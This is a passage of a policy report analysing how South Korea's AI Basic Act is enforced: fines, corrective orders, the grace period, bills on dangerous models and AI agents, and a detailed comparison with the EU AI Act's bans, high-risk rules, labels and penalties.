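The threshold is still useful because it tells developers in advance when to expect duties, and the largest models are still the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. But it works better as a trigger for closer examination than as the only criterion for applying Article 32. A second criterion based on test results would cover smaller models with dangerous abilities, but MSIT would need access to those models and people to test them. This second criterion will be needed more if MSIT follows the presidential council's instruction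 to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact class, because Article 32 would then be the main source of safety duties for general-purpose models.

### Bills on dangerous models and agents

Kim Sung-won's bill of 3 August 2026 would let the state designate models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. According to 안, the sponsors argue that the AI Basic Act has only general rules on high-impact AI, without proper safety management for high-risk models or a response to the cyberthreats they create.

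Designation would let the government respond to what a model can do, even if its training took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. But the institute has six technical evaluators and no right to see a model before release, so for evidence the government would often have to rely on the developer's own tests or wait for an incident. The bill would work much better if developers also had to give the institute access. Companies would also need clear criteria and a way to contest a designation, since "national security" could otherwise justify almost any decision.

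Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 other members filed a bill on agents on 25 June. It would require operators to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risk of security failures and malfunctions when the agent connects to outside systems. This would help with the office assistant, whose supplier might let it prepare payments but not send them. Unlike the computing threshold, the rule would apply to the part of the product that creates the danger. Kim Myung-ju recommends that a person approve irreversible actions, but the bill would require this only if the limits on the agent's permissions included that step.

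A bill filed on 21 July by Chae Hyun-il, also of the Democratic Party, and 11 other members would require a security review before public bodies use AI, control over which systems the AI can access, and measures to stop leaks of public data. These duties would fall on the organisation that uses the AI, which decides what to connect it to. MSIT interprets the Act as exempting private companies that use AI in the same way, so a city office could have to restrict its AI agent while a private hospital using the same product would not.

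## Enforcement: powers, penalties and the first year in force

Only two duties in the AI Basic Act allow MSIT to fine a company immediately for a breach. For most of the others, MSIT must first find a breach and order the company to correct it, and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. Article 40 covers investigations and orders, Article 42 criminal penalties and Article 43 administrative fines.

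### From breach to sanction

MSIT may open an investigation when it discovers or suspects a breach, or receives a report of one. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, lists the duties this power covers: labelling AI output, disclosing deepfakes, managing and reporting the risks of frontier models, and taking the five measures for high-impact AI. If MSIT finds a breach, it may order the company to stop or correct it.

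Under Article 43, a company can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, or disobeying an order.

| Duty | MSIT's first step | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, Article 31(1) | Fine | Immediately |
| Labels and deepfake disclosure, Article 31(2) and (3) | Order | If the company ignores the order |
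| Frontier model safety and reporting, Article 32 | Order | If the company ignores the order |
| Review of whether AI is high-impact, Article 33 | None specified | Never for this breach alone |
| Measures for high-impact AI, Article 34 | Order | If the company ignores the order |
| Impact assessment, Article 35 | None | Never |
| Domestic representative, Article 36 | Fine | Immediately |

The entry for Article 33 follows DLA Piper's list, which omits the review. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) is less precise and gives corrective orders as the sanction for the review and the high-impact measures together. The difference matters little if a company skips the review and its system turns out to be high-impact, because the company will probably have neglected the Article 34 measures too, and MSIT can issue a corrective order for those.

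Article 42 seems unrelated to companies' duties. The Stimson Center counts four cases in which the Act sets a penalty of up to 30 million won. One is a leak of sensitive information by members of the national AI commission. The other three match the grounds in Article 43, so the leak is presumably the offence in Article 42. If so, a company that neglects its duties under the Act commits no crime, however serious the result.

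The quickest sanction therefore applies to some of the simplest duties, because anyone can check whether an app has a notice. MSIT and a company may disagree in good faith about whether a risk plan is good enough, so an order tells the company what to change before it has to pay. But this also means the company has little to lose by waiting for the order.

Suppose a vendor sells fully automated hiring software without a risk management plan, and the software rejects qualified older applicants for a year. One of them complains to MSIT, which may investigate but does not have to. If the ministry investigates and orders the vendor to write a plan, the vendor can comply and pay no penalty for the year it had none. The order would not reopen the employers' decisions to reject those applicants, because it concerns only the vendor's conduct.

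MSIT's strongest power is ordering a company to suspend a product, which could cost the company far more than any fine. But the Act's only penalty for defying the order is the same 30 million won. A company that earns more than that from the product in a day might keep offering it, although it would risk its reputation and its government contracts. Article 43's three grounds also don't cover refusing to hand over documents or misleading an inspector, either of which could prevent MSIT from finding the breach.

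### Foreign companies and their representatives

Article 36 requires some AI business operators without an address or place of business in Korea to appoint a representative who has one, because MSIT would struggle to inspect offices abroad. The duty applies to companies with total sales of at least 1 trillion won a year (about 670 million dollars), AI sales of at least 10 billion won (about 6.7 million dollars) or about a million daily Korean users. It also applies to any that MSIT has fined for disobeying a corrective order.

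*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article by Min for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes these thresholds as so high that they spare all but the largest technology companies. That is fair for the thresholds on total sales and number of users, but a medium-sized AI company could reach the one for AI sales. The last condition is a problem because MSIT must first order and fine a foreign company without having anyone in Korea to deal with.

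According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits the safety results for frontier models, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures for high-impact AI. A foreign image generator with two million Korean users would need a representative, but that person would have no stated role in labelling, the duty most relevant to its product.

The maximum fine for not appointing a representative is also 30 million won. A representative's annual salary could easily exceed that, so a company that cared only about cost might prefer the fine. Large companies with Korean customers probably have other reasons to comply, such as their relations with the government.

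### What the grace period suspends

The grace period covers both investigations and fines. Accounts differ because MSIT's plan changed before the Act took effect.

In June 2025 MSIT told the new president's planning team that it might temporarily suspend the fines, which would have a similar effect to delaying the provision, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*. At a parliamentary audit on 29 October, Hwang Jeong-a of the Democratic Party asked the government to relax the rules on fines and investigations. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister in charge of MSIT, acknowledged that start-ups felt pressured by the investigation power and said he was considering a grace period, according to Asia Economy.

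When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft Enforcement Decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year "for administrative fines" only. On 24 December it refused to suspend the Act's duties but again promised to hold back fines, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). On 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, it extended the grace period to investigations, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). Sources that mention only fines describe the earlier plan.

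MSIT made an exception to the grace period that allows it to investigate serious cases. Shin & Kim, citing the ministry's January press releases, say it covers serious social problems such as loss of life or human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists damage to the nation. The reports do not specify whether MSIT would fine a company that ignored an order resulting from such an investigation.

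The term "human rights violations" is broad and could include discrimination by a hiring tool. But Shin & Kim write that MSIT will investigate only in "very exceptional circumstances", and the ministry decides what qualifies. A job applicant with a well-founded complaint cannot count on an investigation before the grace period ends.

The duties themselves have applied since 22 January 2026, as Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, points out in the column 정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. He advises companies to document why they consider a system not to be high-impact, since otherwise they cannot prove they did the required review. The advice is also good after the suspension ends, when a company without such records would have little to show an inspector.

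There were good reasons to give companies time. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, cited by the Stimson Center, 98% did not feel ready to comply. The government signed the Decree only a day before companies had to follow it, and MSIT revised two of its guidelines within a week. One member of parliament had proposed delaying the rules until January 2029, which would have been much worse for the people the rules protect.

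Suspending investigations was still a mistake. MSIT could have waived the fines while still inspecting companies and ordering corrections. This would have taken a well-meaning start-up some time but cost it no money, and the ministry would have learned which rules companies misunderstood. Most fines require an order first, and Shin & Kim count orders among the suspended measures, so the wider grace period halts nearly the whole enforcement process.

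MSIT has not announced when the grace period will end. It is to last "at least one year", a phrase Lee was still using in late August 2026, so it cannot end before 22 January 2027. MSIT is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. According to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, it hopes to finish in January 2027 and intends to publish the revised guidelines by the end of June. If the revision is late, MSIT will have to choose between extending the grace period and investigating companies under guidelines it is about to replace.

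It could avoid this choice by ending the suspension in stages, as the Stimson Center recommends. The rule on domestic representatives could come first, because most of its thresholds are numerical. The high-impact duties could follow a few months after the new guidelines.

### The record to December 2026

There is no public report of MSIT investigating a company, issuing a corrective order or imposing a fine under the Act between 22 January and early December 2026. MSIT may have made unannounced informal enquiries. Given the grace period, the lack of sanctions is very weak evidence about how many companies comply.

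The ministry also hasn't published how many systems it has confirmed as high-impact or not high-impact. Its online service for requesting confirmation opened on the day the Act took effect. According to Lee's column, a company submits an overview of the product and the training data. The answer takes considerable time, and the ministry can extend the deadline, so Lee advises companies to allow for this when scheduling a launch.

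Companies have made more visible use of the support desk, which gives free advice but does not decide whether a system is high-impact. The 461 online enquiries that 조 reported in September come to nearly 60 a month, a modest number for a law that covers every business offering generative AI. Given the start-up survey, the more likely explanation is that many companies have not yet looked closely at the rules, though it may be that most find them clear.

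MSIT could make the confirmations more useful by publishing its answers without the companies' names. A lender could then see how the ministry had treated a similar scoring system, and outsiders could check whether it applied the criteria consistently.

Some companies consider the lenient start a success. 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the US cloud company, described Korea's approach as a reference for AI regulation elsewhere. The report links this view to the authorities' focus on guidance instead of punishment in the first year. AWS sells AI services in Korea, so it benefits from light enforcement, but its wish for similar rules across countries is reasonable.

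### Why the fines deter so little

The maximum fine equals 0.003% of annual sales for a company with sales of 1 trillion won, the first threshold for foreign operators. The maximum does not rise with a company's size, its profit from the breach or the number of people harmed. The Stimson Center concludes that the amount would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies and recommends raising it.

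Stimson Center gives the example of Grok, the chatbot of the US company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. It notes that the Act would only have required a label on these images, with a fine of up to 30 million won if the label was missing. This slightly overstates the penalty, because a company can be fined for a missing label only after it has ignored an order.

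MSIT defends the low penalties as part of its "minimum necessary regulation", which is meant to let the industry grow. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a start-up with ten employees, but it does not justify the same ceiling for a global company, since a fine based on sales could be small for the start-up and substantial for the global company.

Korea already uses such fines for data protection. An amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act allows the PIPC to impose a surcharge of up to 10% of total sales for data breaches that are repeated or caused by intent or gross negligence, according to The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026). The amendment also reduces surcharges for companies that had already invested in protecting data. For a company with sales of 1 trillion won, the maximum surcharge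 would be 100 billion won, more than 3,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

The PIPC has imposed large penalties even under the older rules. In August 2025 it ordered SK Telecom to pay a surcharge of about 134.8 billion won after hackers obtained the data of some 23 million subscribers. The case did not concern AI, but SK Telecom also develops one of Korea's leading language models. The company would face a penalty of at most about 1/4,500 of that amount for ignoring an order under the AI Basic Act.

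Min, a privacy lawyer, concluded from the September 2025 draft of the Decree that data protection law would be the only Korean law with enough force to deal with AI. The difference in penalties supports this for companies that misuse personal data. Korea's criminal law can also punish individuals severely, such as those who make sexual deepfakes. But neither body of law helps much when a company's carelessly designed AI injures someone without misusing personal data. The Iruda penalty, too, covered only the misuse of personal data.

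### One ministry as promoter and regulator

MSIT runs the competition for sovereign foundation models and also enforces the rules that apply to them, and these two roles could conflict. If one of the models broke the labelling rules or crossed the threshold for frontier models, MSIT would have to investigate a project it had selected as a national champion. A strict decision could embarrass the ministry as well as the company.

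The presidential council is not an independent check. The president chairs it, and its members include ministers as well as outside experts, according to DLA Piper. It was originally called the National AI Committee, and Min reads the later addition of "Strategy" as a sign that the government had moved its attention from oversight to economic growth. The name is weak evidence of that, but the council's powers also support Min's reading, since it can direct policy but cannot sanction anyone.

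Before the Act passed, MSIT answered such criticism by saying it was balancing promotion and regulation. The ministry knows the technology and the companies, and a separate regulator would need years to build the same expertise. Other authorities also retain their powers. DLA Piper expects the PIPC to deal with personal data, the Korea Media Communications Commission with communications and the Fair Trade Commission with competition, including where AI is involved.

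This answer works for harms that fall within another authority's field, but not for the duties on frontier models or the general duties on high-impact AI, where MSIT alone decides whether to act. Parliament could leave guidance and funding with MSIT and give investigations to a separate body that does not depend on the industry's success. A smaller step would be to require MSIT to publish how many complaints it receives and what it does with them.

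### Compensation, and accidents caused by agents

The Act gives victims no claim to compensation, and its administrative fines go to the state. Anyone harmed by AI must therefore sue under another law.

The government replies that redress belongs in other statutes, and these could provide it. But none of them yet makes it easier to prove what went wrong inside an AI system, and MSIT has no duty to share what it learns in an investigation with the victim.

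A bill pending in parliament could reduce the cost of suing. According to The Korea Herald, it would extend class actions, now allowed only in securities cases, to all damages claims, including those over harm that occurred before the law took effect. Hundreds of rejected job applicants could then share the cost of one lawsuit, though they would still need a legal basis for their claim and access to evidence.

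AI agents make fault harder to assign because several companies may contribute to one action. Suppose a travel firm offers an agent that books and pays for trips. One company developed the model, another connected it to payment systems, and the travel firm runs the service. After an update, the agent misreads a refund notice and books the same flight 40 times. The customer sees the charges but cannot tell whether the model, the connection or the travel firm's settings caused them.

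Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at parliament's research service, discussed this problem at the November 2026 seminar that 김 covered. An agent can take many steps quickly, so it is hard to establish afterwards which one failed. He wants the law to separate the roles of the companies involved and to require records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also asked who should be responsible when a model works properly at delivery but develops a fault through later training or an update.

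The Act addresses little of this. It requires companies to keep records for high-impact AI, but booking flights is not on the list of high-impact areas. The travel firm may keep logs anyway to protect itself, but it can choose what they contain and when to delete them.

Human approval would prevent some accidents, but Jeong argues that a check after the agent has finished may come too late, and that approving every step defeats the purpose of having an agent. He would decide in advance which actions need a person's consent, much as Kim Myung-ju proposes for payments.

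MSIT's power to order a company to stop a breach is of limited use against an agent that does its damage within minutes. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Incidents involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while those involving economic or social harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional one. Giving MSIT more authority would therefore solve only part of the problem, and suppliers would also have to build agents that someone can interrupt.

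Perez notes that an older statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Parliament could connect that provision to the AI Basic Act by specifying who may stop an AI agent, on what evidence, and when it may run again.

The government has not yet settled how to assign responsibility for agents. Jeong warned against adding rules merely because people expect problems. He wants lawmakers to first assess how much a rule would reduce the risk and how much it would burden companies and society. That is sensible for new duties on how agents are designed, but there is less reason to delay requiring records, which are fairly cheap to keep and would supply the evidence for such an assessment.

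### Revising the Act

Parliament first amended the Act's content before the Act took effect. The amendment passed at the end of December 2025 and became law on 20 January 2026. Parts of the amendment, including the reorganisation of the presidential council and support for specialists, applied two days later with the rest of the Act, as Shin & Kim explained in their newsletter on the draft Decree.

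The rest took effect later, on 21 July 2026, because the government first had to settle the details in a revised Decree. Since then, public bodies have had to give priority consideration to AI products and services when they buy, according to 이데일리. The Decree includes a procedure for confirming which products qualify. The July changes also give people who have difficulty using AI more support and a say in policy.

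The amendment also defined training data and allowed companies and universities to set up AI research institutes with MSIT's approval. These changes mostly promote AI. Neither law firm mentions any change to investigations or fines, so the revised Act encourages public bodies more strongly to buy AI without giving MSIT stronger means to deal with a faulty product.

The presidential council wants a more thorough revision. It prepared its action plan in about 100 meetings over three months, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회, and finalised it in February 2026. In Task 34 of the plan, the council criticises the Act's regulatory provisions as unclear, unfair, hard to enforce and inconsistent with other countries' rules. It had considered postponing the Act, but that required parliament's cooperation, so it decided to have MSIT correct the problems afterwards.

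Some corrections need only a new decree, notice or guideline. The council told MSIT to define more precisely which users deserve protection in which situations, simplify record-keeping and reporting, remove requirements that are technically impossible, and reduce overlap with other laws. Parliament would have to amend the Act to change the protected group from users to affected persons and to divide duties more clearly between companies.

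These changes are useful, and the first would matter most to the rejected job applicant. But the council's list omits higher fines, a separate regulator and a route to compensation. Even if MSIT carried out every item, affected persons would have clearer rights but still only weak means of enforcing them.

MSIT's study group on improving the Act has more than 40 members, recommended by academic bodies, industry associations, civic groups and the council, according to Digital Today. Civic groups, which considered the discussion inadequate when parliament wrote the Act, therefore have a part in this one. Members of parliament introduced bills over the summer without waiting for the group, but none of those 안 describes would raise the general maximum fine.

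The council's legislative principles of 6 November 2026 are meant to bring order to the many proposals. Ha Jung-woo, the council's standing vice-chair, said that members of the current parliament were filing AI bills at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous one, according to 조. He wants companies to be able to predict the rules and citizens to feel safe. The principles could prevent contradictory duties, but they make the weaknesses of the AI Basic Act more important, because ministries must now look to the Act before proposing a separate law.

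Ten days later, the government announced that it would improve the Act to support innovation by companies, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. Given that stated aim, the next amendment is more likely to clarify or reduce companies' duties than to raise the penalties for breaking them.

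## Comparison with the European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, almost six months before Korea promulgated its own law, but the EU is applying its act in stages, and some of the main duties will not apply for at least another year. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The EU AI Act's bans on eight practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Its transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. On the same day, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models, according to 이 and 남 (2026) in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*. Companies whose AI generators were already on the market had an extension until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, as the legal briefing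 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Two new bans also took effect that day.

The rules on high-risk AI, the EU's counterpart to high-impact AI, were also due to take effect in August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

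| Rules | EU | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025; two more since 2 December 2026 | None |
| Most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| Notices and labels | 2 August 2026; marks from existing generators since 2 December 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| Hiring, lending, education and similar uses | 2 December 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
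| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 22 January 2026 |

Korea's duties for hiring and lending started more than 22 months before the EU's. The grace period has offset most of that lead so far. But if it ends in January 2027, MSIT will be able to enforce rules on hiring software ten months before any European authority can.

The Korean law firm Hwawoo, quoted by 이 and 남, warned companies that the EU had postponed the deadline but kept the requirements. That is true of most duties, but some systems will be exempt for much longer. A provider that has a type of high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes the design. The Omnibus confirmed that this covers later copies of the same system. A vendor could therefore launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling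 the same version to private employers for years.

### Practices the EU bans

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* lists the EU AI Act's eight original bans. They cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately. They also cover emotion recognition at work and in schools, using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Several of the bans have exceptions.

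A ban matters most to people at risk when they cannot easily refuse consent. In South Korea, an employer who wanted to use software to read employees' moods from their faces would have to comply with data protection law, but could ask employees for their consent, which few can comfortably refuse. The EU bans employers from using such systems except for medical or safety reasons.

The two new bans cover sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. The EU wrote them partly in response to "nudification" apps. A provider breaks a ban if its system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks a ban if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes. The EU's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse,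 filtering its output and detecting abuse. A business that uses any AI system to make such material also breaks a ban, even if the system has good safeguards.

The EU Act's ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions, so it excludes a crude cartoon of a classmate, however humiliating. It also does not cover a pupil who makes a deepfake privately, because the Act does not regulate personal, non-professional use. Criminal law has to deal with such cases, and Korea's is already strict on them.

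Korea and the EU differ in what they require of suppliers. A company whose image generator undresses people in photographs can comply with Korea's AI Basic Act by labelling the result, as in the Grok case, whereas the EU has required the company to prevent such images since 2 December 2026. Korea could copy this EU rule more easily than any other because it is short, it leaves legitimate image tools on the market, and Korea's voluntary principles of August 2026 already set much the same standard for suppliers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told 이 and 남 that the government might consult the EU's detailed criteria when it amends the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

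### High-risk and high-impact AI

The EU classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. It also qualifies if it poses a serious risk in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

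Korea's ten areas overlap with the EU's, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the Korean classification as simpler. The EU list names migration and the courts, which Korea's does not, although some decisions about migrants could fall under Korea's category for public bodies. The EU list also covers vocational training, while Korea's stops at secondary school. Because the EU includes the management of workers, software that assigns shifts can be high-risk there, but whether Korea would treat it similarly is still an open question. Korea lists nuclear facilities separately.

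The EU and Korea differ more in their checks before sale than in their lists. An EU provider must assess whether its system meets the requirements, declare that it does, and attach the CE mark, which European toys and appliances also carry. Providers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, do this assessment themselves, but biometric systems may need an outside body to do it. Korea has no such step. An operator must have its plans and records in place, but it does not have to declare that the product meets a standard.

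Critics of the EU Act have long objected to self-assessment, which is a weak check if nobody looks at the result. Registration makes it somewhat stronger. Providers must enter most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database. A provider that believes its system is harmless even though it falls in a listed area must also register it, and must document its reasons before selling it. The Omnibus shortened this entry but kept the duty, and authorities can ask to see the reasons. A Korean company that decides its system is not high-impact files nothing. A journalist investigating hiring software in Korea would first have to find out which products exist, without a list like the EU's to start from.

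The EU and Korean rules on impact assessments differ less than they first appear to. The EU assigns the assessment to the organisation using the AI, as Park wants Korea to do. But the EU duty covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so ordinary private employers are exempt. The EU rule therefore benefits loan applicants more than job applicants. Korea's separate law on public administration will require public bodies to carry out assessments from February 2027, nine months before the EU duty begins.

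The two systems may also become more alike in how they handle impact assessments. MSIT says in its guideline on these assessments that it will adapt the guideline once the EU publishes its own template. Park asks why Korea then hurried to apply its law before the EU's was complete.

### One hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a vendor develops software that scores job applications, and a reseller licenses it unchanged to a supermarket chain. The chain's recruiters invite only applicants with high scores to interview. A woman returning from a long career break gets a low score and hears nothing.

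| | EU, from December 2027 | Korea, if recruiters make the final choice | Korea, if the software decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Full high-risk duties, self-assessment and registration | Probably no high-impact duties | High-impact duties towards the chain |
| Reseller | Checks the CE mark and may not sell a system that breaks the rules | Probably no high-impact duties | High-impact duties towards the chain |
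| Supermarket chain | Oversees the tool and informs applicants | None | None, since it counts as a user |
| Applicant | Notice, explanation and a right to complain | No enforceable claim under the Act | No enforceable claim under the Act |

In the EU, the vendor must manage risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. So someone should have asked before the launch whether the software penalises career breaks. The vendor may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias if no other data would do and it deletes the sensitive data afterwards.

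The chain must also assign suitable people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to decide on them. The rules bind both the chain and the vendor even though recruiters make the final choice. The EU Act exempts systems that only perform minor or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, and scoring applicants is profiling.

Under MSIT's guideline, hiring software counts as high-impact only if it is fully automated, so a recruiter's involvement keeps it out of that category. If the chain let the software reject people by itself, the vendor and the reseller would owe duties to the chain, but these would give the applicant no rights. The EU gives resellers few duties because they neither build the system nor choose the applicants, which supports Park's objection to Korea's heavier burden on them.

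EU law also covers a chain that develops the software itself. A company that builds a system for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, with the full set of duties. The Korean bank's argument that it supplies loans, not AI, would not work in the EU.

If the chain instead turns a general chatbot into a scoring tool, it becomes the provider of the new system. The chatbot's developer is no longer responsible for that system but must cooperate with the chain. The European Union's Omnibus made this duty more specific. The developer must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. In Korea, a developer only has to make an effort to help.

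In the EU, the applicant can ask the chain to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, and she can complain to the national authority. In Korea, she can report a suspected breach to MSIT, but if the tool isn't high-impact, there may be no breach to report.

None of this helps someone whose application the software rejects in December 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the EU's complaint and explanation provisions, but the right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, which starts in December 2027. Until then, an applicant in Paris has to rely on data protection law, much like an applicant in Seoul. The wait could be longer if the vendor puts its tool on the market before the classification starts and never significantly changes it. Neither AI law gives the applicant a claim to compensation.

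### Labels

The EU assigns each transparency duty to whoever can carry it out. Providers of AI systems that generate content must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is fake, and they have a similar duty for some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Chatbot providers must ensure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric data must tell the people affected.

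Korea's law places duties on the company that supplies the AI service and protects that company's user. In the earlier cosmetics example, the image firm must put a visible mark on the realistic picture, but the cosmetics company can crop it out. In the EU, the image firm must embed a hidden mark, and the cosmetics company must also disclose any deepfake it uses. A shopper in Europe is therefore better protected when the advertisement shows a real actress saying something she never said.

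It is less certain that the EU rules cover an AI-generated picture of a woman who doesn't exist. The EU defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic, so a company could argue that an invented face resembles nobody. Korea's broader definition clearly includes the picture because it covers anything that is hard to tell from reality. However, the EU's duty is more useful because it applies to the company that shows the picture to the public.

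Korea's advance notice requirement is also broader. It covers every high-impact or generative product, while the EU requires notice only for people who deal directly with an AI system or are affected by certain systems. Park's objection that users already know they are using AI is fair for someone who has just opened a chatbot, but not for job applicants, who are not covered by the Korean notice.

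### General-purpose models

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of Korea's threshold. The model in the earlier example, trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, would exceed the EU's threshold but not Korea's.

The EU and Korean thresholds also work differently. In the EU, a provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission and can try to show that the model is less dangerous than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. The Korean government cannot designate models below its threshold, though Kim Sung-won's bill would give it a similar power.

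Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties resemble those in Korea's Article 32. The EU also requires providers of ordinary general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them and to publish a summary of the training content. Article 32 gives a Korean start-up that builds a product on someone else's model no comparable right to information.

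A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the EU duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It sets deadlines of two to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents, depending on the harm. Korea's draft notice would set a shorter deadline of 24 hours. Park suggests that following the code may create a presumption that a company complies. According to the Omnibus, it creates no such presumption, though providers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

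The Commission also has stronger powers of inspection. Its AI Office can demand access to AI systems under its supervision, inspect and seal premises, and appoint independent experts. The AI systems it supervises, as distinct from models, are those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large platforms and search engines, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. Korea's AI Safety Institute has to ask companies for access. Neither the EU nor Korea requires general-purpose models to be approved before release.

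Both laws also leave a gap for AI agents. The office assistant that pays the wrong invoice would probably not be high-risk in the EU, and its model is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The EU would require documentation from the model's developer but would not set a specific limit on what the assistant may do with a client's money.

### Fines

The EU caps fines at a share of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The caps are 7% or 35 million euros for banned practices, 3% or 15 million euros for most other breaches, and 1% or 7.5 million euros for giving authorities false information. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies.

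| Maximum fine | Large firm, turnover of 10 trillion won | Small firm, turnover of 1 billion won |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, any breach that can lead to a fine | 30 million won | 30 million won |
| EU, false information (1%) | 100 billion won | 10 million won |
| EU, most duties (3%) | 300 billion won | 30 million won |
| EU, banned practices (7%) | 700 billion won | 70 million won |

Korea's maximum fine is 0.0003% of the large firm's turnover, while the EU's 3% tier allows a fine ten thousand times as high. The two maximums are the same for the small firm, and Korea's is higher for any firm smaller than that.

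These are upper limits, and authorities must keep fines proportionate, so most would be much lower. In Korea, a company can usually avoid a fine by complying once it receives an order. The EU's AI Office first sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company can end the case by offering binding commitments. But if the office finds a breach, it can impose a fine together with the order. It can also impose recurring payments on a company that refuses an inspection, which is not a ground for a fine in Korea.

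A large fine protects people at risk mainly by giving companies a reason to prevent harm. A vendor facing a possible 300 billion won penalty has reason to pay for bias tests that a 30 million won penalty would not justify.

### Whether Korea protects too little or the EU regulates too much

Korean civic groups want bans and stronger protection on the European model, and the NHRCK has largely supported them. In September 2025 it also urged parliament to be careful about postponing the Act's regulatory provisions. Park objects to the European model itself. He argues that AI mostly adds to harms that already exist in each field, so a single set of duties for hospitals, banks and power stations duplicates existing law and fits none of them well.

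The Omnibus gives Park some support. The European Union admits that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. It has also addressed overlaps he warned about by moving machinery to that sector's own safety law and letting the Commission limit duties where other product laws protect people equally well.

However, they concern products such as lifts and medical devices, which already have safety laws and inspectors who understand them. Hiring software has no such regulator, and the EU postponed the rules for such software without removing them. It also added two bans in the same regulation, which is inconsistent with a general retreat. Park's objection is therefore convincing for machines but much weaker for decisions about people. He and the civic groups agree on who deserves protection.

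The Future of Privacy Forum's table supports the civic groups' claims about bans and fines, but it compares the two statutes as originally passed. It predates the MSIT guidelines that exempted hospitals and employers, so it overstates how protective Korea is. It also predates the EU's delay, so it overstates how close the EU is to full protection.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, recommends judging a rule's legal force separately from the resources and institutions behind it. It finds that the EU gives rights and risk controls a clear legal basis but depends on technical standards and capable authorities to put them into practice. The delay to the EU's high-risk rules confirms this dependence. Korea avoided the same problem partly by requiring less, so the delay does not make Korea's rules better.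 An authority needs a technical standard to judge whether hiring software is accurate enough to sell, but not to check whether a company has written a plan.

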